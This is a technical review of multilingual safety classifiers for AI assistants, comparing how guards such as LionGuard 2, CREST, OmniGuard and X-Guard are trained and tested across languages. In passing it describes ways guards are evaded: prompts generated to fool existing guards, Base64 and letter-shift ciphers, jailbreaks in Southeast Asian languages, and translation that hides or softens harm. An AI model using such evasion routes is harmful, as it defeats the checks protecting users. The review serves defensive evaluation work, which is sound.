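Tan and colleagues, most of whom work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, trained LionGuard 2 mostly on what people in Singapore write online. The guard covers English, Chinese, Malay and, partially, Tamil. Its training set has only 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from local forums, 2,098 comments that a language model rewrote as questions to a chatbot, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. The only non-English text is what occurs naturally in Singlish. The guard can classify Chinese or Malay because it uses a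 multilingual embedding model.

Tan and colleagues used language models for most of the labelling and chose the models by comparing them with people. Six people and six models labelled a small set of examples. For each person in turn, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, so those three labelled everything, and the researchers dropped texts on which the three disagreed. This gave better results than a majority vote, but it also removes many of the borderline cases that a guard will have to classify in use.

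The main test set for LionGuard 2 is RabakBench, which much of the same team built and described in *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some of the Singlish texts are forum comments or rewritten comments. To produce another 293, one language model wrote prompts designed to fool existing guards, another analysed the mistakes, and a person removed unnatural results.

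To prepare for translating the set, Singapore-based language professionals spent three rounds choosing and correcting 20 model translations per language. GPT-4o mini then used the most relevant of these as examples when it translated the rest. Without such examples, translators tended to soften insults or misread slang.

On the Singlish texts, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1, far ahead of Amazon's service at 69.6, Microsoft's at 66.0, OpenAI's at 64.0 and Google's at 62.5. It scored 87.8 and 78.4 in Chinese and Malay, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. In Tamil it scored 66.6, lower than Google's service, Llama Guard 4 and an earlier version of LionGuard.

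RabakBench favoured LionGuard 2 because it uses the same harm taxonomy and the same three labelling models as LionGuard 2's training data. Its adversarial prompts also targeted Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's services, although Google's service, which wasn't targeted, did no better. Because 76.6% of RabakBench is harmful, a guard that flagged every text would get an F1 of about 86.7. The commercial services evidently missed a lot of harmful Singlish, but LionGuard 2's F1 doesn't show that it can tell harmful Singlish from harmless Singlish. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asia, RabakBench also mostly reflects people talking to each other, because its prompts come from forums.

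A smaller test avoids some of these problems. Native speakers wrote and labelled its 391 cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless requests that contain alarming words. The last row below is calculated from the number of harmful cases.

| Guard | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | All (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 40.7 | 70.6 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 81.2 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 72.6 |
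| Google | 59.8 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.4 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI | 53.8 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 43.0 |
| Amazon | 22.2 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Flagging every case | 83.8 | 83.7 | 66.7 | 79.0 |

LionGuard 2 still leads in Chinese and Malay, by 4 and 9 points, but its Tamil result puts it behind Microsoft's guard overall. Across the whole set, no guard is more accurate than flagging everything, which would be useless in practice. Accuracy on a set with so much harmful content is therefore a poor guide to how often a guard would wrongly flag ordinary users' messages.

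### Generating local examples

Collecting forum comments works when a language has busy forums and the research team can read it. Tasawong and colleagues wanted data in eight languages (Burmese, English, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese), so they generated it with language models.

Each example starts from a country, one of 53 cultural topics and a target label. One model turns these into detailed writing guidelines. A model tuned for Southeast Asian languages then writes the prompt in the persona of someone of a given age and sex from that country. The country matters because neighbouring countries can celebrate the same festival differently. During Songkran, the new year festival, people bathe Buddha images at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so advice that suits one country can be inappropriate in the other.

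For labelling, a model reasons about each example ten separate times and each time picks one of five levels, from safe (0) to harmful (1) in steps of 0.25. The final score is the average:

harm score = sum over levels of (severity of the level × share of runs that chose it)

If six runs choose "sensitive" (0.5) and four choose "sensitive-harmful" (0.75), the average score is 0.6. Scores below 0.33 count as safe and scores above 0.66 as harmful, so this example gets the middle label, "sensitive". Averaging keeps borderline cases in the middle, where a single run would often give a confident answer. Ten runs per example is far too slow for live filtering but acceptable for preparing data.

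The team also trained a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, and removed the examples it could label with confidence. This cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 samples per language. Harmful synthetic prompts are often commands and safe ones are often questions, so a model can learn to tell them apart by phrasing instead of harmfulness. Astroware's paired prompts target the same kind of shortcut.

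Native speakers wrote none of this data, but 32 of them then checked 100 samples each. They rated 79.51% as good in both label and writing, 12.25% as correctly labelled but awkward, and 8.24% as poor. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the model sometimes switched to Thai or English. As with translation, quality was lowest in the language where the generating model was weakest.

On *SEA-SafeguardBench*, whose samples native speakers wrote or verified, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on responses. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. ShieldGemma, a guard built mainly for English, scored 75.1 on prompts, only 4.4 points lower, and 55.2 on responses. SEA-Guard's generated training data may well explain its large lead on responses, but the guards also have different underlying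 models, and SEA-Guard's were chosen for their skill in Southeast Asian languages. The SEA-Guard and *SEA-SafeguardBench* papers also have the same lead author.

### Is native data better than translated data?

A fair comparison would train the same model separately on equal numbers of native and translated examples in one language, with labels from the same source, and test both versions on native text from a different source. None of the studies above does this. PolyGuard's real and translated sets differ in size, the kinds of harm they contain and who labelled them. CultureGuard and IndicGuard compare one kind of machine-made text with another.

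Tan and colleagues argue that "localised data matters most". LionGuard 2 had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 when trained on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 when trained on both. Public English data was therefore a poor substitute for local text on these tests, most of which were Singaporean. However, the comparison used ordinary English data rather than translated data, and the researchers don't report matching the sizes of the datasets.

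They came closer to a fair comparison when they had GPT-4o mini translate their Singlish comments into Tamil, which kept the source texts the same. On RabakBench's Tamil texts, a guard trained only on the Singlish originals scored 50.9, while one trained on the Tamil translations scored 21.2. Combining the Singlish with Malay and Tamil translations gave 23.1.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. That is plausible, but RabakBench's Tamil texts are also GPT-4o mini translations, though made with expert examples, so unnatural Tamil alone shouldn't have hurt performance so much. The embedding model may also have contributed. It places English sentences and their Tamil translations much further apart than English and Malay ones (average similarity 0.325 against 0.749), and Tan and colleagues didn't retrain it. In the same experiment, the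 final LionGuard 2 scored 66.5 in Tamil with no native Tamil in its data, which is 85% Singlish and 15% ordinary English.

Translation is still worth using despite this failure. It raised F1 by more than 17 points in Joshi and colleagues' comparison, which fine-tuned the language model itself. A developer starting from an English guard should probably translate first, then collect local text for the slang and harms the guard still misses. The local text needn't be extensive, since LionGuard 2's training set is about 1% the size of PolyGuard's.

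## Languages with little or no training data

Developers can translate training data into a few dozen languages and find local text in even fewer. In every other language, a guard relies on cross-lingual transfer, which means classifying text correctly in a language it had no safety training data for.

### Why transfer happens, and what weakens it

The language model underneath a multilingual guard learns from raw text in many languages before its safety training. It turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, or vectors, even across languages. Suppose a guard has learned from Spanish examples to flag requests for help with poisoning a dog. The same request in Galician gets a vector close to the Spanish one, so the guard will probably flag it too, even though its training included no labelled Galician examples.

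In the simplest guards, this comes down to a short formula. The guard multiplies the vector v by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and flags the text if the result is above zero:

score = w · v + b

If translating a sentence shifts its vector by d, the new score is

score of the translation = w · v + b + w · d

The label stays the same unless the last term pushes the score across zero. Borderline prompts have scores near zero, so their labels change first. The shift may also be similar for every sentence in a language, which would make the guard either flag more harmless text or miss more harmful text in that language. Most guards are more complicated than this, but similar reasoning applies.

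Transfer is weaker when the underlying model was trained on little raw text in a language, because the model places sentences in that language less accurately. This may be one reason LionGuard 2 did worst in Tamil.

The way models split text into tokens adds to the problem. XLM-R, the general text model CREST is built on, has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for 100 languages, and the languages with the most text get the largest share. Words in other languages break into short fragments that mean little by themselves. Bansal and Mishra blame this for CREST's weak results in Icelandic, whose words take many different forms. An unfamiliar script can make this worse, because the language then shares few tokens with those the guard trained on.

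### CREST: training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra used XLM-R itself to choose CREST's training languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, and averaged the resulting vectors for each language. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 100 averages into eight groups. Some groups follow language families, such as the one with Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian and Galician. Others do not, such as the one that includes Georgian, Arabic and Turkish, and the one that includes Esperanto, Filipino and Indonesian.

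From each group they picked one to three languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish for the group above and Swahili for a group of African languages. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R on all 13 to label text as safe or unsafe. They tested it on translations of six English safety datasets.

The larger CREST model's F1 scores were almost as high in languages it wasn't trained on as in its training languages. Among the training languages, it averaged 86.3 in English, 85.7 in German and 85.6 in Spanish. Among the others, it averaged 86.1 in French and Italian and 85.3 in Portuguese. Its average across 11 low-resource languages it wasn't trained on was 84.8, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese.

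However, four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so they can't reveal over-blocking. Separating them from the two tests that also include safe prompts changes the picture (the averages are calculated from the published scores):

| Larger CREST model, average F1 | English | 11 untrained languages | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests with only harmful prompts | 88.7 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Two tests that include safe prompts | 81.7 | 77.5 | 74.2 |
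| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |

On the harmful-only tests, CREST does as well in languages it wasn't trained on as in English. When the test includes safe prompts, its F1 in these languages is 4 points lower than in English, and more than 7 points lower in Thai. Most of this gap doesn't show in the six-test average. CREST seems to catch at least as much harmful text in Thai as in English, so most of the Thai drop probably comes from safe prompts flagged by mistake.

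Script made less difference than Bansal and Mishra suggest. They report more stable results in languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Galician and Slovenian, but the six Latin-script languages among the 11 average 84.9 and the other five average 84.6. Icelandic, which has the lowest score, is one of the six.

Training on a related language helps, but training on an unrelated one provides most of the benefit. A version of the guard trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 across six Indic languages, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained version scored only 0.8 points higher than the Hindi-trained one.

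Training on both Hindi and Chinese raised the Indic average to 87.6, which Bansal and Mishra take as a sign that the two languages complement each other. The whole gain came from tests that contain only harmful prompts. On the two tests with safe prompts, the combined version scored lower than the Hindi-only version (75.3 versus 76.8), so the extra data may just have made the guard flag more prompts.

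Training on data in the target language added little. In Assamese, a guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and the Hindi-trained guard scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored 86.1 and the Sindhi-trained guard scored 85.6. However, the training data and tests are machine translations, and better Assamese data might have given the Assamese guard a larger lead. On IndicSafe, a South Asian test set with local safety annotations, the larger CREST model scored 81.8 in Indic languages and 84.9 on the English version.

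These results support training on a few languages and relying on transfer for the rest. They don't show that the clustering helped, because Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen some other way.

### OmniGuard: reading the assistant's middle layers

CREST depends on how well a small text model represents each language. *OmniGuard* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small classifier on the vectors that one of the assistant's own layers produces as it processes a prompt. The classifier therefore needs no language model of its own and adds almost no computing time.

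To choose the layer, Verma and colleagues measured how closely each one matches English sentences with their translations:

U-Score = average similarity between an English sentence and its own translation − average similarity between an English sentence and the translation of a different sentence

Without the subtraction, a layer that gives every sentence a similar vector would score well. They computed the score for Llama 3.3, an assistant with 70 billion parameters, using 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. The ciphers are encodings of English, such as Base64 or shifted letters, that attackers use to get past filters. For natural languages the score peaked at layer 57 of 81.

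The training data consisted of 2,800 English examples and their translations into 28 natural languages and eight ciphers. The remaining 24 natural languages and 12 ciphers were used only for testing. On four toxicity tests, average accuracy was 73.4% with layer 57, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer. The last layers may work poorly for a multilingual classifier because they mainly serve to predict the next word, which depends on the language.

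Accuracy fell less outside the high-resource languages than it did for other guards:

| Accuracy (%) | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |

PolyGuard is better in high-resource languages and OmniGuard in low-resource ones. OmniGuard's low-resource figure includes some languages from its training set, such as Maori.

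For a stricter comparison, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on OmniGuard's training languages and tested both models on the languages and ciphers they had left out of training. OmniGuard averaged 81.9% accuracy and PolyGuard 75.1%. As with CREST, most of the tests appear to contain only harmful prompts, because a classifier in the paper's main comparison that flags almost nothing scores close to 0% on five of the seven tests and about 50% on the other two. On those two, which evidently include safe text, PolyGuard scored slightly higher than OmniGuard (74.1% to 72.8% and 72.3% to 71.4%). OmniGuard's higher average therefore comes from catching more harmful prompts, not from separating harmful and harmless text better.

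The original PolyGuard also outperformed OmniGuard on 5,000 Ukrainian texts that were not translated from English, about half of them toxic. PolyGuard classified 76.1% of the texts correctly and OmniGuard 73.1%. Neither guard had been trained on Ukrainian.

OmniGuard does worst on ciphers, where the U-Score is much lower because Llama represents the encoded text poorly. Among natural languages, its accuracy tends to be lower where Llama is worse at classifying sentences as positive or negative. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that if the assistant doesn't understand a language, the classifier may not detect harm in it. This limitation matters less than it would for a separate guard, because an assistant that can't understand a request is less able to help with it. The method requires access to the assistant's internal vectors, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it.

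### Neighbouring languages with different results

A guard can transfer much better to some languages than to others, even when they share a script and have similar grammar. Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard on ten Indic languages and English, then tested it on six more Indic languages. Its F1 on prompts averaged 87.9 across the ten Indic languages it was trained on. In the six others, it was 83.9 in Nepali, 82.9 in Assamese, 80.6 in Maithili, 79.1 in Sanskrit, 76.9 in Dogri and 75.3 in Konkani.

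The loss is 11 points in Dogri and nearly 13 in Konkani, although the paper describes it as marginal, at roughly 4–8%. Performance transferred worst on cultural content. On responses about culturally specific harms, the guard scored 70.5 in Konkani, compared with an average of 82.5 in its training languages.

A likely cause of these differences is that Konkani and Dogri have much less text for the underlying Gemma model to learn from. Script doesn't explain them, since Nepali and Konkani both use Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Konkani is also closely related to Marathi, in which IndicGuard scored 88.6. If Bramhecha and colleagues produced these tests with Google Translate, like the rest of their data, some of the errors may come from poor Konkani translations rather than from the guard.

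Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, compared how well existing guards detect unsafe prompts in English and in Southeast Asian languages. They built a set of more than 260,000 prompts in English and nine languages of the region. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% in the regional languages, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 60% and 29%. For jailbreak prompts in the regional languages, Llama Guard caught 41% and OpenAI's service caught 22%.

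Shan and Yang then trained their own guard, starting from SeaLLM, a general model built for Southeast Asian languages. Before this training, SeaLLM scored an F1 of only 26% as a guard, so being built for those languages wasn't enough. Afterwards it scored 98%, though on the researchers' own benchmark.

### When the gap is over-blocking

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives separate error rates for safe and harmful prompts in each group of languages:

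| Language group | 0.8B: safe prompts flagged (%) | 0.8B: harmful prompts missed (%) | 4B: safe prompts flagged (%) | 4B: harmful prompts missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
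| Average | 23.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 2.5 |

In the Indic and Southeast Asian rows, the smaller guard catches more than 90% of harmful prompts but also blocks about two-thirds of safe ones, which makes it close to unusable there. A test with only harmful prompts would show the high recall but not the false positives.

Astroware compares these false positive rates with an English rate of 4.3%, but that figure is an average over seven other tests, all in English. The English rate in the table is 22.1%, so the Indic rate is about three times the English rate, not sixteen times. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Arabic-script languages have about the same rate as English, so the script shortcut can't fully explain the Indic and Southeast Asian rates.

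These rows probably cover fewer languages than their names suggest. Astroware describes the table as an internal evaluation, but the averages fit PolyGuard's 17-language test set, which has ten European languages, three East Asian ones, and one for each of the other rows. Weighting the rows in those proportions reproduces every average to within rounding, while weighting them equally would put the smaller guard's average false positive rate at 35.8% instead of the table's 23.9%. The overall F1 scores, 86.1 and 88.0, also match those Astroware reports for PolyGuard's test. Each row's F1 and error rates imply that about 43% of its prompts were harmful, which is what we would expect if every row used translations of the same prompts.

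PolyGuard's test includes one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If this inference is right, the guard flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai, and Astroware has published no error rates for the other seven Indic and five Southeast Asian languages in the guard's training data. The guard could do worse in some of the other Indic languages, since they all have less text available than Hindi. It could do better in Indonesian and Vietnamese than in Thai, since they use the Latin alphabet.

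The larger model doesn't solve the problem. It flags fewer safe prompts in both rows but misses more harmful ones, so part of the change comes from greater leniency. Adding training data can reverse the gap. In Astroware's early tests, harmful prompts were much more likely to get through in translation than in English. The released guard, trained on data in 46 languages, mostly errs by blocking too much.

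Llama Guard 3 misses more harmful responses in Burmese than in English. Tasawong and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter version on assistants' responses and found that it flagged 7.4% of the safe ones in both languages. Its F1 was 79.5 in English and 56.6 in Burmese, so the whole gap comes from harmful responses it failed to flag.

Llama Guard 4 has different problems in two languages from the same region. Its F1 was 57.8 in Tamil and 53.9 in Tagalog, compared with 76.1 in English. In Tamil it flagged 29.5% of safe responses. In Tagalog it flagged 7.2% of them, about the same as in English, so its low F1 there must have come from missing harmful responses. An operator who saw only the F1 scores might make the guard stricter in both languages, which would block even more harmless text in Tamil.

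### African languages, and languages without a test

Few of the guards with published results list any African language, so tests in these languages mostly measure how well training in other languages carries over. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with about 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. A language model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. Google Translate translated the prompts from English, and native speakers checked the translations and labelled the prompts.

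Nearly half of the guards scored an F1 (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) of 53.1% or lower. Random guessing would score about 50%, since the test has about as many safe prompts as unsafe ones. A larger model didn't necessarily help, as ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version did better than its 27-billion-parameter version. General-purpose language models did better than the dedicated guards. The guards tested include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and PolyGuard, none of which is advertised as supporting an African language. CREST and HaloGuard are advertised as supporting at least one, but the paper doesn't list them among the guards it tested.

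CREST's average F1 of 83.9 in Hausa looks much better, but it comes mostly from tests that were translated from English and contain only harmful examples. CREST could score very differently on the AfriGuard test. Azime and colleagues trained small guards on their own data, and these were competitive with models up to 30 times larger. The comparison favours the small guards because their training data came from the same source as the test, but it suggests that a modest amount of checked data in a language is worth collecting even when some ability transfers from other languages.

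Two other African test sets, TukaBench and UbuntuGuard, appeared earlier in 2026. Azime and colleagues describe the existing sets as small, typically with a few hundred items per language.

Other languages appear on a guard's list of supported languages but have no published score. CREST's list includes Somali, Xhosa, Malagasy, Kurdish, Uyghur and Kyrgyz, but the CREST paper has no separate result for any of them, and none is among the test languages of OmniGuard, IndicGuard or AfriGuard. Somali is also one of seven African languages in HaloGuard's training data. Astroware held back up to 70% of its examples in the lowest-resource languages to measure how well HaloGuard generalises, but its results by language group have no row for African languages. X-Guard was tested on machine translations into 132 languages, which may include some of those above but make up less than a tenth of the 1,600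 languages that the *Omnilingual MT* models can translate.

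## Translating the prompt into English before classifying it

A guard that can't process Somali can still classify a Somali prompt if another model translates it first. In this approach, called translate-then-classify, software first detects the language of a message. A translation model then translates any non-English message into English, an English guard classifies the translation, and the operator applies the verdict to the original message. In one example from the X-Guard paper, a user writes in Nepali that they feel lonely and need money, and asks how to make methamphetamine at home. The English translation preserves the request, and the guard labels it unsafe.

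PolyGuard and CREST also use translation, but only to prepare training data, which is translated once and can be filtered for bad translations before training. An operator who translates incoming prompts has to translate every message and classify the result, even when the translation is bad. However, the guard needs no safety data outside English, and the operator can replace the translator or the guard without retraining the other.

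### A break-even calculation

Suppose a share q of harmful prompts are still recognisably harmful after translation. The recall of the whole pipeline is then

recall = q × (recall on good translations) + (1 − q) × (recall on bad translations)

Suppose a translator preserves the harmful meaning of 85% of harmful prompts, and an English guard catches 92% of those and 20% of the rest (all invented figures). The pipeline then catches 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.20 ≈ 81% of harmful prompts.

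The alternative is a multilingual guard that reads the original. If its recall is 0.75, the two approaches break even at

q = (0.75 − 0.20) / (0.92 − 0.20) = 0.76

The translator can therefore hide the harm in nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts before the pipeline's recall drops below the multilingual guard's. If the multilingual guard has a recall of 0.85, that share is only about a tenth.

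This model's biggest omission is false positives. A mistranslation can make a harmless message look threatening. The Levantine Arabic endearment "to'borni", for example, literally means "may you bury me". A pipeline that breaks even on recall could still be the worse choice because it blocks more ordinary users.

In the model, q is also a fixed average, but in practice it will be lower for slang than for textbook prose, and attackers can look for the languages and phrasings where it is lowest. These attacks depend on the assistant understanding something that the translator doesn't, which can easily happen when a small translator is placed in front of a strong multilingual assistant.

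### X-Guard

X-Guard translates prompts into English before classifying them. Upadhayay and Behzadan started with mBART-50, an open translation model that could already translate 49 languages into English. They suspected that its training data contained little harmful text, so they fine-tuned it on about 39,000 responses to harmful prompts, which Google's translation service had translated into 132 languages. Those translations are the 5 million data points in the paper's headline. They trained the classifier, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 untranslated examples instead.

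Several judge models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 2, labelled those examples. A text counted as unsafe if at least two judges labelled it unsafe. Two judges aren't a majority of the panel, so this rule makes flagging more likely than a majority vote would. The classifier writes a short assessment of the text before giving its label.

X-Guard is less accurate outside English because it makes more of both kinds of error. The share of unsafe responses it missed rose from 4% in English to 35% in the other languages, and the share of safe responses it flagged rose from 1% to 23%. If recall on bad translations is again 0.20, the higher miss rate corresponds to a q of only about 0.59. The rise in false positives is just as serious, but the break-even formula doesn't account for it.

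Some of this damage may have happened when the test responses were translated out of English, before they reached X-Guard. But the test was also easier than real use in one way, because X-Guard's translator was trained on output from Google's translation service, which probably translated the test too. Messages typed by real users will be less like that training data.

X-Guard was least accurate in Manipuri (53.8%), Bambara (54.4%), Chichewa (56.0%), Twi (56.1%) and Tajik (56.5%). About 54.6% of the test responses were unsafe, so flagging every response would have been more accurate than X-Guard in Manipuri and Bambara. The results also cover some languages that CREST lists without a separate score. X-Guard's accuracy was between 70% and 73% in Xhosa, Malagasy, Kurdish, Uyghur and Kyrgyz, but 57.5% in Somali.

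X-Guard did worse in French and Spanish than in Burmese (76.9%) or Khmer (75.4%), even though far more text is available in French and Spanish. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced several low scores to particular translation failures, and suspect that extending the translator to 132 languages made it worse in some of them. That fits the Spanish result, since the translator's Spanish output matched reference translations less closely after fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain the French result, because the French translations improved.

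Llama Guard 3 offers a comparison with a guard that reads the original text. The figures below are accuracy on the same test, and the averages are calculated from the published scores:

| Language | X-Guard, translating first (%) | Llama Guard 3 8B, reading the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
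| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Average without English | 77.8 | 79.3 |

X-Guard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 in four of the seven languages but has a lower average. Its score drops 19 points from English to that average, compared with 13 for Llama Guard 3. X-Guard has the lower average even though the same kind of judge panel labelled both its training data and the test, which gives it an advantage. The two guards also differ in size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of translation.

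### How often translation wins

*Translate, Then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison of small toxicity classifiers that read the original text with English-capable classifiers that read a translation. It uses ten datasets of toxic and harmless text in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. The translators were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, NLLB and a version of the Llama model fine-tuned for translation.

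The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The table shows the best result of each kind. "Same source" means that the classifier was trained on data from the same source as the test data. Operators seldom have such training data.

| Language | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Original text, classifier trained on same source | Translated text |
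|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu | 0.38–0.46 | – | 0.44–0.49 |

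Translation beat the classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat those trained on the same source in three of seven languages, and tied with them in two more when scores were rounded to two decimal places.

Four of translation's 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, are worthless because the winning AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Neither approach reached 0.5 in Hebrew or Hindi either. These scores are the best of several pipelines, so it is odd that none reached chance level. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset, so a problem with that dataset or its labels is at least as likely as a failure of every classifier. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one approach beat chance, losing only in Arabic.

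The way Bell and colleagues chose winners also favored translation. For each language, they took the pipeline that scored best on the test itself, and they had more combinations of translator and English classifier to pick from than classifiers for the original text. Using the same multilingual classifier on both the original and the translated text removes part of this advantage, and translation still won in 12 of 16 languages. The Amharic score of 0.99 looks too high for labels as subjective as hate speech, especially since the translator was an 8-billion-parameter Llama and Amharic has the least web text of the 17 languages.

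To see what drives the benefit, Bell and colleagues kept one English classifier and one multilingual classifier the same and varied the translator. Translation helped more in languages that have more web text and in languages that the translator handled better. They warn that translation could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. The effect of translation quality makes sense, but the effect of web text is less certain. The four Dravidian languages from the suspect dataset are among the five languages with the least web text, so they may account for much of the trend.

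The study tested toxicity classifiers rather than guards with a full harm taxonomy, but one of its experiments used a setup closer to a modern guard. Bell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each text directly, and then to judge its own English translation of the text. Translating first improved accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. The model evidently used its knowledge of those languages better when translating than when judging toxicity.

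### The guard that translation has to beat

An operator today would compare translation with a multilingual guard, which is a stronger alternative than most classifiers in that study. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores for several guards on the untranslated prompts of RTP-LX. WildGuard, which was trained for English, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard and a Qwen3Guard model scored about 85 and 88 in Arabic.

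Someone who already runs WildGuard could improve on its Arabic score of 17.3 with almost any competent translator. But even a perfect translator would raise that score only to about 94, and replacing the guard would achieve most of that gain. The gap between perfect translation and a replacement guard is wider in RTP-LX's group of less common languages, where PolyGuard scored 78.6.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) shows the same pattern in fact-checking. When the researchers translated Romanian claims into English, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 17.89% to 50.53%, still far below its 80% on English claims. A Qwen model that was more accurate on the original Romanian improved less, from 34.21% to 42.63%. In Greek, too, the model that was weaker on the original text gained far more. Translation helps most when the classifier performs very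 poorly in the original language, which multilingual guards are making less common.

Translation can also make a capable model perform worse. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used hateful memes from six language communities to test models that read both images and text. Translating the captions lowered performance, while prompting in the meme's own language generally helped, though not for every model. The setup put translation at a disadvantage. The study left the words inside the images untranslated, so caption and image could be in different languages, and it translated captions into all the other languages in the study, not only English. The result still suggests caution about translating jokes and political references, which rely on shared culture.

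Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, had five language models classify ordinary Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in Urdu and then in English translation. Depending on the model, 15.9% to 31.6% of the labels changed, and 2.4% to 9.9% of posts went from normal in Urdu to hateful or offensive in English.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe that last group as harm missed in Urdu. Some of it probably is, but they didn't check either verdict against the human labels in this comparison, so some posts may be harmless and only look worse in translation. The choice of translator also mattered. When three models were tested on a sample of 125 posts, 12.0% to 15.2% of labels changed with Google Translate and 19.2% to 24.8% with a small version of NLLB.

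None of these 2026 studies compares a current multilingual guard on original prompts with a current English guard on good translations of the same prompts, using human labels and separate error rates. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that open guard models of 17 to 30 billion parameters tend to block too much outside English, and lists translation before classification among the remedies it had not tested. Without that comparison, the claim that translation would reduce over-blocking is a guess, and X-Guard's 23% false positive rate is evidence against it, at least for a weak translator.

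### What goes wrong in use

Translators often soften slang. If a slur is also the ordinary word for an animal, the translator may use the animal's English name, and the English guard then receives a harmless remark. Upadhayay and Behzadan list native slang and culturally specific harm among X-Guard's weaknesses. A guard can still flag a prompt that has been mistranslated. When they tested a Maithili request about burning down a local government office, the translation was inaccurate but still mentioned damage to the building, and X-Guard flagged it.

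A translation model with safety training may refuse to translate harmful text. This also happens when developers prepare training data, but the consequences are worse during filtering, because an English guard may well label the polite English refusal safe and let the original message through to the assistant. The most harmful messages are the most likely to get through this way.

Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary translation data, which lowered its refusal rate in every language. People checked a sample of refused texts and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. AUC improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones. An operator can also search the output for refusals and send the refused messages to a second translator. Sanitised translations are harder to catch because they read like normal text.

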